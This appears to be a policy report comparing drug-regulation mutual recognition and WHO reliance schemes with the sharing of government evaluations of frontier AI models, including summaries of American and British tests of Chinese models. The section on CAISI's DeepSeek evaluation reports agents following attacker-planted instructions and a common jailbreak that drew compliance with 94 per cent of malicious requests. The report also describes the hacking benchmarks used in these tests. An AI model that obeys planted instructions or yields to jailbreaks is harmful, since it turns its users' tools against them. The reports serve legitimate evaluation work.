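*Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex* (Abdoo, 2019) gave the FDA's first figures. By December 2019 the agency had deferred 157 inspections in the EU after reading European reports, or about 75 a year. The FDA made roughly 1,700 drug inspections worldwide in 2019, and Europe had more than 1,000 registered drug plants, according to BioPharm International's *FDA Moves Forward on Mutual GMP Inspections with Europe* (2017). EU inspectors had also made 29 inspections at the FDA's request, and the FDA had made 14 at the EU's. The saving is modest, but it probably understates what the agreement can do, because Germany and several other countries joined only in the last months of the period counted.

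Deferring an inspection saves an inspector's time, but patients benefit only if she spends that time somewhere more useful. The National Academies looked for evidence of benefit from similar agreements worldwide, some two decades old, and reported a "dearth of data". Most of the agreements did not call for an evaluation of their effects on health. Abdoo accepted that the FDA needed more than counts of inspections. The case for mutual recognition therefore rests mainly on the reasonable assumption that a second visit to a good plant adds less than a first visit to an unknown one.

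The agreement does not yet cover human vaccines or medicines made from blood plasma, and it excludes blood, tissues, and gene and cell therapies. The annex required a joint committee to consider including vaccines and plasma products by July 2022, but EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026) still lists them as undecided.

The FDA's recognition covers only routine surveillance inspections. Either side may ask the other to carry out a pre-approval inspection, but the FDA wants to understand its partners' pre-approval programmes thoroughly before using them regularly. Inspectors check data during pre-approval inspections, and an evaluator of a foreign AI model most needs help with checks of that kind. After 28 years, the EU and US drug regulators still each do most of these checks themselves, even though they are on friendly terms.

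Regulators have been slow to apply the annex to the plants that worry them most, those in third countries such as India. Article 8.3 lets each side use the other's reports on these plants but does not require it to. In 2020 the National Academies urged both sides to start at once, because they found no reason to doubt that inspectors who were competent at home were also competent abroad. The EU began using FDA reports on these plants on 1 October 2025, after a pilot. Its national regulators can now postpone their own inspection of a plant if they decide, case by case, that the FDA's report is satisfactory. For veterinary medicines, which the 1998 annex had already covered, the FDA completed its assessments of EU regulators on 29 May 2026.

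### The seven criteria applied to AI institutes

A similar agreement for AI would let a British official rely on an American institute's findings about an American developer, and vice versa. The table applies the seven criteria to the three most likely partners, with developers in place of drug plants.

| Criterion | CAISI (US) | AI Security Institute (UK) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power to inspect against a standard | No, works by voluntary agreement | No, tests by invitation | Power since August 2026, but no detailed standard for tests |
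| Manages conflicts of interest | Doubtful, because it also defends American companies abroad | Depends on developers' goodwill for access | The Commission also promotes European AI |
| Evaluates and reduces risks | Evaluates, but cannot require changes | Evaluates, but cannot require changes | Can do both, with little record so far |
| Oversees developers in its territory | Only those that sign agreements | Only those that let it in | Developers must report their most capable models |
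| Sufficient resources | $10 million a year | About eight times as much | More than 125 staff in 2025, many of them not technical |
| Trained, qualified staff | Recent departures and no permanent head | Large technical team | Can appoint outside experts |
| Power to act | None of its own | None of its own | Fines, restrictions and recalls |

CAISI would fail the annex's test because it cannot compel a developer to do anything. Other parts of the American government can, as the export controls of June 2026 showed, but the test applies to the regulator itself.

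CAISI's conflict of interest would be harder to correct. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among the centre's tasks representing American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Under mutual recognition, CAISI would have to inspect American companies on behalf of those governments. If it found a serious fault in an American model, its report could lead to the kind of foreign restriction it is meant to prevent. Drug regulators also face pressure from industry, and company fees pay for much of the FDA's review work, but the FDA is not responsible for protecting American drug makers from European regulators.

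The centre has also moved closer to the president's staff. In October 2026 the administration was planning to transfer three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to a news report summarised in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official attributed the plan to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department, which the centre belongs to. In November two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's leaders to report to it informally, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Critics fear this could lead the centre to alter or mute its findings, while others think it could bring more influence and perhaps more money.

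More money would help CAISI. Its $10 million a year is about what the FDA expected to spend in the 1990s just on assessing whether European drug inspectors were competent. METR's investigation of one incident at OpenAI used about $400,000 of computing, or 4 per cent of CAISI's annual budget. CAISI's director lost the job within days of being hired in April, the replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now fills in. An authority seeking recognition from the FDA had to hand over four complete inspection reports. CAISI had stopped publishing its own reports by August, when Congress began to ask why.

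The British institute would do better on money and staff, but it would still fail on legal power and the power to act. The government set it up to test models and advise ministers, and said at the time that it was not a regulator. It also depends on the goodwill of companies whose investment ministers want for Britain, and it has recruited from some of them. A questionnaire like the FDA's could reveal personal ties, but the institute would still have a reason to stay on good terms with a developer that can refuse it access.

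The AI Office comes closest to passing in its formal powers. It can demand information, test models and have the Commission fine a developer. Companies must also notify it of their most capable models, which gives it something like the list of plants that EU drug regulators sent to the FDA. However, it has held its enforcement powers only since August 2026, and the FDA would not have recognised an inspectorate that had completed fewer than four inspections.

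### No common standard to inspect against

Even three well-funded institutes with full legal powers would lack an equivalent of good manufacturing practice (GMP). The American and European definitions of GMP differed in 1999, but inspectors on both sides could already recognise a contaminated tank or a missing batch record, and their detailed rules have since become very similar. AI testers have no comparable rules about how many attempts to give a model, which tools to let it use or what counts as a pass. On 24 November 2026 CAISI asked for public comments on a draft guide to measuring uplift, the extra help a model gives someone attempting a task, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The guide is a start, but it covers only one kind of test. The EU's Code of Practice sets out what developers should report but leaves most of the choice of tests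 to them, and the American framework has not been published.

Without a common standard, a foreign institute's conclusion that a model poses "no serious cyber risk" is of little use. It could mean that the model failed once at an easy exercise, or that skilled testers spent a month trying to make it succeed and couldn't. Article 8.5 of the drug annex suggests a partial solution, in which governments exchange findings and each draws its own conclusions. An American report might state that a particular version of a model broke into a particular network on two of fifty attempts, with a given set of tools and a time limit of four hours. A British official could use that without accepting any American view of what risk is tolerable. The official would also need the transcripts to check for cheating and crashed runs.

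Two competent institutes could get different results from the same test by chance. For example, the Americans might see two break-ins in fifty attempts and the British six in fifty, which would make the model look three times as dangerous in London. If the true break-in rate were the same in both places, chance would divide the eight break-ins at least that unevenly about 27 per cent of the time. Drug inspectors have a related problem, because a plant changes from day to day. The FDA describes each inspection as a snapshot and expects regulators who reach different results to discuss why. AI institutes would need to do the same, and could then pool their attempts, which drug inspectors cannot do.

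Findings about a model also go out of date sooner than a report on a well-run factory, because developers update their models often. The National Academies thought mutual recognition agreements were not agile enough to keep up even with changes in medicine. An AI agreement would probably have to settle methods and access in advance and require new findings to be exchanged for each important version.

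Secrecy would also be harder to manage for AI models than it was for drugs, where a change in the law and written promises were enough to let the FDA share trade secrets. Under the executive order of June 2026, the process for measuring models' hacking ability is to be classified. Britain already exchanges much classified information with the United States and could probably obtain the results of these measurements more easily than the AI Office, which serves 27 governments.

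### The American and British institutes' agreements

The closest thing in AI to the drug agreement is a partnership that began on 1 April 2024, when the American commerce secretary and the British technology secretary signed a memorandum of understanding. The two countries' AI institutes were to develop a common approach to testing, carry out at least one joint test on a publicly available model and consider exchanging staff. They jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release later that year, and the Chinese model Kimi K3 in 2026.

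These tests resemble the joint inspections and observed audits that came before the 2017 annex. Each institute can see how the other works and where its methods are weak. But the memorandum did not oblige either side to accept the other's findings, hand over a report within a fixed time or run a test on request. It also gave neither institute a right of access to any developer, since neither government had such a right to share.

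In September 2025 the two governments promised closer work between the institutes as part of a wider technology deal. By December, newspapers were reporting that Washington had suspended the deal over trade disputes. The National Academies had warned that agreements made through trade talks could be slow and costly, and wanted medicines regulators to lead their design. Three members of its committee wanted trade negotiators excluded altogether. The memorandum also could not stop the White House from delaying the British institute's access to new models in September 2026. Under an agreement like the drug annex, Britain could at least have requested the American findings and expected an answer within a fixed number of days.

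### Article 39 of the EU's AI Act

EU law does provide for foreign testers of AI, though for a different purpose. Under the AI Act, some products need a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that an EU country has approved to check products before they go on sale. Article 39 lets an organisation established outside the EU do this work if the EU has an agreement with its country. It must meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies, which include independence from the developer, competent staff and confidentiality, or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. The Act's preamble encourages the Commission to seek mutual recognition agreements for this purpose.

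This would help little with frontier models. Notified bodies assess some of the systems the Act calls high-risk, such as certain face-recognition software and AI built into medical devices. For most other high-risk uses, including software that ranks job applicants, the developer may check its own product. General-purpose models come under a separate chapter, which requires no certificate from a notified body, and the AI Office supervises their developers directly. An American laboratory approved under Article 39 could therefore certify a face-recognition system for sale in Europe, but not the latest Claude or GPT model.

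The 1998 EU–US agreement has no annex on AI, so the two sides would first have to negotiate one. The laboratory would also have to apply the EU's rules, in effect acting on the EU's behalf. The drug annex requires less of each side, because an Italian inspector applies European rules and the FDA then judges the findings under American rules.

### Whether mutual recognition needs trust first

One objection to mutual recognition is that it works only between countries that already trust each other, so it is least available where an evaluator needs it most. The FDA's agreements support this objection, since it has them with the EU, Switzerland and the United Kingdom but not with India or China. People interviewed for the National Academies said that regulators were more likely to rely on each other when their legal frameworks were similar. They gave the example of Canada and Australia, which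 also share a language.

The history of the EU agreement partly answers the objection, because the process created much of the trust it needed. The FDA did not trust all 28 regulators at the start, and five of the first 12 audits it observed were of agencies in Eastern Europe. It recognised those agencies after watching them work, reading their reports and, in Slovakia's case, strictly limiting what it would accept. After the heparin deaths of 2008, American, European and Australian regulators had also run a two-year pilot in which they coordinated inspections of ingredient plants, many of them in China and India. The pilot gave them some experience of one another's inspectors before they had to rely on one another's reports. However, these regulators were from allied countries with similar laws, and building trust still took years.

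Friendly relations between governments may not be enough for them to rely on each other's checks of AI models. The United States has little to gain from hiding unsanitary conditions at a New Jersey tablet factory from the British, but it regards the abilities of its best AI models as a matter of national security.

The two sides of an AI agreement would also have less to exchange. The drug annex gave the FDA information about more than 1,000 European plants and gave the EU information about American ones. Britain and the EU have few frontier developers, so they could offer the Americans few inspections in return. An agreement would look more like one-sided reliance, in which a country uses another authority's findings without offering its own. Britain might instead offer expertise in exchange for access, since its institute has about eight times CAISI's budget and could take on some of the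 testing.

Full recognition between the United States and China is unrealistic. Washington would give little weight to a Chinese institute's assurance that a Chinese model had passed its tests, and Beijing would probably view CAISI's assurances the same way, since CAISI's task list refers to "adversary" systems. Each side could still find the other's factual findings useful if it could check them. When a Chinese developer publishes a model's weights, an American tester who receives the exercises, settings and transcripts behind a Chinese result can rerun the test and check whether the results match.

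## How regulators with few staff use other regulators' work

The FDA spent years deciding whether it could trust European inspectors. Most countries have too few staff to do the same, and the World Health Organization (WHO) runs a system that spares them much of the work. WHO (2026) estimates that 70 per cent of countries have weak or inadequate systems for overseeing medicines and vaccines. Their regulators often practise reliance, which means using another authority's findings without any duty to accept them. Most governments would have to do something similar with frontier AI models, because they have no leading developer under their jurisdiction and too few people who can test a model.

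### Prequalification

WHO has no legal power over drug companies, but UN agencies and donor-funded bodies such as the Global Fund, which pays for the treatment of AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, use its prequalification programme to decide which products are good enough to buy. These buyers spend billions of dollars a year on medical products. A manufacturer that wants their orders sends WHO a dossier and opens its plant to inspectors. By the end of 2025 WHO had listed more than 1,700 products, including medicines, vaccines and diagnostic tests.

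Many of WHO's assessors come from countries that will use the medicines. The group that assesses finished medicines has 31 experts from 20 countries, 15 of them African, according to WHO's *Department of Regulation and Prequalification* (2026). In a 2008 survey cited in *Combating poor-quality anti-malarial medicines*, 3 of 83 prequalified medicines failed quality tests, compared with 29 of 48 others. Careful manufacturers are probably more likely to apply for prequalification, so WHO's checks may not explain the whole difference, but the list of prequalified medicines helps buyers either way.

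A prequalified medicine still needs approval in each country where the company wants to sell it. WHO's collaborative registration procedure speeds this up. To sell a malaria tablet in Zambia, for example, a company sends the Zambian regulator the same technical dossier it sent WHO. It also signs a form allowing WHO to share WHO's findings with Zambia. WHO's *Collaborative Registration Procedure for prequalified medicines and vaccines* specifies a separate form for each country. Within 30 days WHO posts its assessment, inspection and laboratory reports on a restricted website. The regulator normally names up to three officials who can open them, and each must sign a confidentiality undertaking.

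Under the rules in WHO (2016), the regulator then has 90 calendar days to decide, not counting time the company spends answering questions, though WHO expects most decisions within 60. The regulator may reject the tablet, approve it for fewer uses or inspect the factory itself, but it must tell WHO why if it departs from WHO's conclusions. WHO advises the regulator to check that the product is the same one and to concentrate on whatever depends on local conditions, such as how long the tablets keep in a hot climate, rather than repeat work already done well.

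The company can leave the procedure at any time, and the regulator must then stop using the reports.

A parallel route lets regulators with few staff use reports from regulators such as the EMA and the British, Swiss and Australian authorities. *Facilitated Regulatory Pathways through Reliance* (Roldão Santos, 2025) describes these reports as unredacted. A regulator in Malawi can therefore see more of a European inspection report than European regulators were for years able to see of an FDA inspection report.

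### How much time it saves

By December 2025, 69 national authorities and the Caribbean Community had joined the procedure for prequalified medicines and vaccines. This procedure, the parallel route, and newer versions for diagnostic tests and insecticides together produced 198 registrations in 2025 and 1,712 in total. These are national approvals, so a medicine approved in ten countries counts ten times.

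Rethink Priorities' *An overview of WHO Prequalification* put the median time to a national approval at 90 days under the procedure, against about two years without it. In 2025, 53 per cent of registrations of prequalified products met the 90-day target, down from 69 per cent in 2024, while on the parallel route the share rose from 46 to 67 per cent. The median on that route was still about 110 working days, or roughly five months, because it includes the time companies took to answer questions. Companies choose which products to put through the procedure, so the comparison with ordinary approvals isn't a controlled one, but selection alone is unlikely to explain a gap of more than a year.

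Zambia's regulator saved a great deal of work by relying on the EMA's review of lenacapavir, a drug that prevents HIV infection, but it had to wait for the EMA to finish. The EMA reviewed the drug for use outside the EU during the first three quarters of 2025. Zambia then approved it on 4 November after 12 working days, and Zimbabwe took 18. Neither could have assessed a new drug from scratch that fast. South Africa had received its own application in March, while the EMA was still working, and approved the drug at the end of October, a few days before Zambia.

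### Deciding whose work to trust

A regulator with few staff cannot audit the EMA before relying on it, so it needs someone else to judge which authorities are competent. WHO is replacing its older label of "stringent" regulators with WHO Listed Authorities, which it chooses by evaluating each regulator's performance. By the end of 2025 it had listed 41 authorities from 38 countries. Indonesia joined that year, along with Australia, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom.

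Regulators also cooperate on factory inspections through the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), which dates from 1995. Its members share a guide to good manufacturing practice and train inspectors together. PIC/S (2026) describes the arrangement as legally non-binding, but joining is hard. Members examine a candidate's laws, licensing, quality system and training, and then a PIC/S delegation watches the candidate's inspectors at work in plants. Jordan submitted a complete application in January 2021, received its visit in April 2025 and became the 57th member authority in January 2026. Members also reassess one another regularly, according to Pink Sheet's *PIC/S Considers New System For Monitoring Compliance By Members*.

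Membership does not oblige a regulator to accept another member's report. In March 2020, when the pandemic stopped most of its travel, the FDA began using other members' inspection reports more, including reports from 13 regulators with which it had no agreement of its own. GAO found that the FDA combined these reports with other information. The FDA did not substitute them for its own inspections, although its binding annex with the EU allows it to do so with reports from EU regulators.

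### Whether it is the same product

Another regulator's report is useful only if it describes the product on sale. WHO counts two medicines as the same if they have the same dossier, manufacturing chain and processes, specifications, and essential information for patients and doctors, such as dosing and warnings. On the parallel route, the company fills in a summary of these details, and the regulator that did the original assessment confirms it.

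After approval, the version of a product registered in a country can come to differ from the version WHO assessed. A company might switch to a cheaper supplier of the active ingredient and tell the Kenyan regulator but not WHO. The Kenyan approval would still appear to rest on WHO's inspection, although WHO had inspected a different supplier. To prevent this, companies must tell national regulators within 30 days about most changes that WHO has accepted, and regulators must report any differences. If the versions no longer match, WHO removes the product from its public list of registrations under the procedure and publishes the reason. These rules depend on someone reporting the change, and a regulator that joined because it had few staff may not notice a change that the company does not report.

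Some regulators also approve products for export only. WHO could list such a product based on that approval but had no full reports of its own to share, so importing countries could not use the collaborative procedure for it.

AI developers can change a model for a single country, so a government that relied on another country's evaluation would need a similar test to confirm that its model is the same as the one evaluated.

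| WHO's test for a medicine | A possible test for an AI model |
|---|---|
| Same dossier | Same model report and test records |
| Same manufacturing chain and processes | Same training, including any later adjustment |
| Same specifications | Same weights, filters, standing instructions and tools |
| Same dosing, warnings and shelf life | Same permitted uses and stated limits |
| Brand name and language of the leaflet may differ | Product name may differ, but the users' language matters |

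The comparison is weakest in the last row. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Swahili, whereas a tablet works the same way whatever language its leaflet is in.

### The rules in countries without a frontier developer

Governments that host no frontier developer have written a good deal about testing AI but have made little of it compulsory. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the laws, guidelines, strategies and draft bills of nineteen countries and the EU as they stood on 30 July 2026. The sample ranges from Kenya and Peru to Japan and the United Kingdom, and includes France and Canada, whose developers Mistral and Cohere fall below the study's threshold for a frontier model.

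The researchers found 136 provisions on evaluating models or verifying claims about them, spread over sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions. Only six are in binding law, and only two of those apply to the company that built the model. One is in the EU's AI Act and the other is in South Korea's Framework Act, although the researchers write in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU has such a duty. Ninety provisions allow self-assessment and thirty allow assessment by an independent third party; some allow either. Most provisions name a kind of test but don't define what would count as passing it.

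These figures describe what the texts say, which may differ from what happens in practice. One long guideline can contribute a dozen provisions, and a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". The finding that the testing bodies are weak is less open to these doubts. Eleven of the jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds.

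Some governments use powers they already have. Japan's guideline on buying generative AI for government requires suppliers to complete check sheets, and officials to verify a system before release and again after a major update to the model. It binds only companies that sell to the Japanese government, wherever they are based. In its guidance, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates asks for a yearly outside review of the cybersecurity of banks' AI suppliers.

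### The international network of institutes

Ten governments' testing bodies already cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which they founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United Kingdom became coordinator when the network changed its name, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

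The network has run three joint tests, beginning in November 2024. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second and third. The second, in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The third, whose results came out in July 2025, tested agents on leaking sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025). The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity part (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network*, 2025). The published lists of participants in the second and third tests include every member except the United States.

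These exercises were meant to improve testing methods, not to approve a model on behalf of other governments, but they led to a common way of writing up results, which reliance needs. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the British AI Security Institute, describes the members' first guidance on good practice, which they presented at a meeting in Seoul in 2026. The guidance covers choosing benchmarks, eliciting a model's full ability, keeping logs, and making settings and scoring comparable between testers. A Kenyan official could more easily use a British result written up this way, much as the common dossier format lets a Zambian reviewer find her way around a file prepared for WHO.

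Secrecy is a harder problem. In an article for the network, the Canadian institute argued that evaluators should publish their aims and methods but withhold sensitive material, such as test questions about biological weapons. Withholding it from the public is sensible, but another government may need it to judge the result. Institutes could share it through a restricted website with a few named readers, like WHO's.

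### Pooled reports or a shared assessor

Pooling reports could avoid much duplicated work. The British institute might test a new American model and, with the developer's consent, send its full report to named officials in Kenya, Chile and Switzerland, who would make their own decisions. If twenty governments evenly split the $400,000 cost of the computing that METR used at OpenAI, each would pay $20,000.

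The developer would need a reason to consent. A drug company accepts WHO's procedure because it brings approval sooner, but an AI company can usually sell in Nairobi or Santiago without any approval. Government purchasing could provide a reason, as donors' purchasing does for medicines. If a group of governments refused to buy a model for public offices until they had seen a report in the agreed form, a developer could satisfy all of them with one evaluation. The governments should improve on WHO's terms by making consent irrevocable for the version tested, because otherwise a developer could withdraw consent as soon as the report turned out badly.

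A permanent shared body would have some advantages over pooled reports. It could recruit testers from countries that have no institute, as WHO does, and it would not belong to any developer's home government. But it would start with no access to closed models, and the US government could object to American companies granting it access. It would also depend on its funders. WHO's regulation department lost 35 experienced staff in 2025, a year of deep cuts in foreign aid. Pooling the reports of existing institutes looks more practical for now, even though the British institute's access to models proved fragile in September 2026.

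The governments would also have to decide which institutes' reports to trust. The network could borrow the most useful part of PIC/S by having members watch one another run real tests. It would have to work much faster than PIC/S did with Jordan, whose application took more than twice as long as the network has existed.

### Borrowed priorities and blind spots

Countries that rely on another country's evaluation also accept the evaluator's choice of what to test. The British institute tests for human uplift, such as the extra help a model gives someone making a weapon. Of the 136 provisions that Schwab and colleagues found, only two mention this kind of test, one British and one from the EU. In the provisions on assessing large-scale risks, fundamental rights and cyber risk each appear 21 times, threats to democracy or mass manipulation 15 times, and chemical, biological, radiological and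 nuclear weapons 11 times. A British report on hacking would therefore interest many of these governments, but a report on biological weapons would not address several of their stated concerns.

Shared mistakes could be worse than mismatched priorities. If the lead evaluator has a one-in-five chance of missing a dangerous ability, there is a one-in-five chance that every country relying on it alone will miss it too. A second, independent evaluator with the same miss rate would cut the chance that both miss it to one in 25. Real institutes are less independent than that, particularly if they follow the same guidance and use the same software. The network's common methods make results easier to compare but make it more likely that everyone overlooks the same thing.

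This is a good argument for keeping at least two lead evaluators with different methods, but a weak one against reliance, because many countries would otherwise have no evaluation at all. Drug regulators reduce the problem by involving relying countries early. When the EMA reviews a medicine for use outside the EU, experts from the countries that will use it take part. An AI institute could likewise invite testers from relying countries before it decides what to test. Kenya is the network's only African member, and the network has no members from Latin America or South Asia.

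Governments that rely on a lead evaluator's tests could use the effort they save to check what nobody else will check for them, such as whether a model's safeguards work in Swahili or whether it gives correct advice about local elections. They could also repeat a sample of the lead evaluator's tests on open-weight models.

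## American and British tests of Chinese models

In April 2026 CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI had no legal power over DeepSeek, but it did not need the company's help because DeepSeek had published the model's weights. On 1 May CAISI (2026) reported that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models.

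President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. CAISI's main reports so far cover models from three companies. It wrote one of the reports with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

| Model (developer) | Published | Tests of ability | Result against American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (DeepSeek) | September 2025 | 13 benchmarks, plus others on security and censorship | Behind on almost every benchmark |
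| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | December 2025 | 8 benchmarks | Below GPT-5 on 7 of the 8 |
| V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | May 2026 | 9 benchmarks | About 8 months behind |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | July 2026 | 9 benchmarks | Level with models about 6 months older overall, and 4 months older in hacking |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | July 2026 | 1 hacking benchmark and 1 simulated network | Well behind the best in hacking |

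### How CAISI obtained and ran the models

In the first report, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted. With a common jailbreak, wording that gets round a model's refusals, the same model answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, while the American models answered 8 per cent.

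CAISI also measured how often the models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives. DeepSeek's V3.1 did so in 5 per cent of its English answers and 12 per cent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for American models. TechRepublic pointed out in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that CAISI ran the weights itself, so the censorship appeared to come from the model and not from a filter on DeepSeek's website. Testing only in English would have missed most of these narratives, especially with Kimi K2 Thinking, which showed a wider difference between languages. On a revised set of questions, CAISI found that Kimi agreed with about 26 per cent of the Communist Party's talking points in Chinese but only 7 per cent in English.

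CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the fullest account of its methods. Z.ai released the model on 16 June, and CAISI finished testing it on 8 July. CAISI staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on cloud servers it controlled. They used a compressed version, which stores each weight less precisely, because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its own customers. To check their setup for mistakes, they repeated two tests for which Z.ai had published scores and got the same results.

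Z.ai helped CAISI without being asked, by publishing its recommended settings. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai had written, and scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it. An evaluator who knew less about the model might have underestimated it by that much.

CAISI also tested GLM-5.2 on hacking, resistance to hijacked instructions and safeguards, areas in which Z.ai had published no results. CAISI found that the model refused most openly malicious questions about hacking but never refused to work on ten tasks that involved writing an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software weakness. It answered sensitive biology questions more readily than American models did, but none of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it.

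### How nine benchmarks become one score

CAISI combines its benchmarks with a method from educational testing called item response theory. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. Every model has an ability θ, every task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that a model solves a task depends only on the difference between them:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of solving it. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole table of results. The models do not all have to take the same tests, because other models' results help show how hard each task is.

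CAISI then puts the abilities on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 multiplies the odds by about 14. On a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93 per cent of the time, and Opus 4.6 about 76 per cent. To estimate how many months V4 Pro trailed American models, CAISI looked for an American model of similar ability and found GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

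Using a single score assumes that a task that is hard for one model is hard for all. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks but scored 44 per cent to Opus's 60 per cent on PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. CAISI gives equal weight to each of five subjects, so strength in mathematics can offset weakness in hacking. A government that worries mainly about hacking should look at that subject separately. The evidence on V4 Pro's hacking ability was thin, because CAISI used only one hacking benchmark, ran only some of its tasks and estimated the overall result of 32 per cent from those.

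Britain's AISI tested the same models with its own tasks. In its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, a model four months older, on 70 short hacking tasks. GLM-5.2 had also matched Opus 4.6 on CAISI's hacking score. On longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gave the longer attacks less weight because it had fewer of them.

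Estimates of the gap can also differ because they use different units. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 per cent. That need not contradict a gap of several months, since almost all leading models now get close to full marks on easier benchmarks. GPT-5.5 led V4 Pro by 3 points, 99 to 96, on one of CAISI's mathematics tests, but by 34 points on PortBench.

### Kimi K3, a week after its launch

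Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The company conceded in *Kimi K3* (2026) that the model trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. People could use K3 through Moonshot's apps and API, but the company did not plan to release the weights until 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

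The testers used ExploitBench, a set of 41 known weaknesses in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. For each weakness, the model receives a vulnerable copy of the software and the patch that later fixed it, and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the software to running arbitrary code on the target. K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 24 per cent.

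Most of the credit on the benchmark is for partial progress, so K3's score does not mean that it broke into 13 of the 41 targets. K3 never reached the last and most dangerous stage, which the best American models reached on an average of 20 targets. Even with no successes in 41 tries, K3's success rate on similar tasks could still be about 7 per cent. The scores also vary somewhat with the setup. CAISI had given GLM-5.2 only 21 per cent on the same benchmark earlier that month, and the institutes did not explain the difference.

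The second test, called The Last Ones, was a simulated company network of about 20 machines. An attacker starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. The two most reliable American models had done so in six and seven of ten.

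The institutes called these results preliminary. They had run only a selective set of tests "due to the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", and they based K3's combined hacking score on ExploitBench alone, so the score had a wider margin of error than other models' scores. The simulated network was also easier to attack than most real ones because it had a planted route through it, no defenders, and no penalty for setting off alarms. K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack.

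These results reveal little about K3's other abilities. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, ranked K3 second to Claude Fable 5 in a private test of long office tasks. The blogger thezvi estimated in *On Kimi K3* that the model was at least four months, and probably six, behind the leading closed models overall.

### What one success in ten supports

K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, a rate of 10 per cent, but ten attempts are too few to estimate its true success rate precisely. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.25 to 44.5 per cent. If the true rate were at the lower end, ten independent attempts would include at least one success 2.5 per cent of the time, and if it were at the upper end, they would include no more than one success 2.5 per cent of the time.

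An attacker who could try twenty times would have about a 5 per cent chance of getting through at the low end of this range, and would almost always get through at the high end.

The comparison with American models is more conclusive. If K3 were as reliable as the model that succeeded seven times in ten, chance would produce a difference this large only about 2 per cent of the time. For the model that succeeded six times, the figure is about 6 per cent. K3 also did worse on the average number of steps. It was therefore very probably worse at this test than the best American models, but how much worse is uncertain.

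More attempts would have narrowed the interval. Ten successes in a hundred, for example, would give an interval of roughly 5 to 18 per cent. AISI estimated that a full-length run on this network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, so a hundred runs would cost about $4,600. AISI said it intended to test K3 properly once the weights were public. TechInformed reported that Moonshot later released them under its own licence, but by late November AISI had listed no further test of K3 on its blog.

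The institutes stopped each attempt after 100 million tokens, the words or word fragments that a model reads and writes. AISI's research had shown that a higher limit can raise a model's measured ability. According to thezvi, K3 typically used many more tokens than its American rivals to get its benchmark scores, so the limit may have lowered its results more than theirs. AISI also conceded that it had probably slightly underestimated GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, because it had not tried to get the best possible performance from each model.

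### The comparison with a medicine bought in a shop

A drug regulator can buy a foreign medicine in a pharmacy and analyse it without the manufacturer's help. Its laboratory can measure how much active ingredient a tablet contains, how fast it dissolves and whether it contains known impurities. The laboratory can't tell from the tablet whether the factory was clean or whether the company threw away bad results. It may also miss a contaminant that nobody thought to look for, as the standard heparin tests did before 2008.

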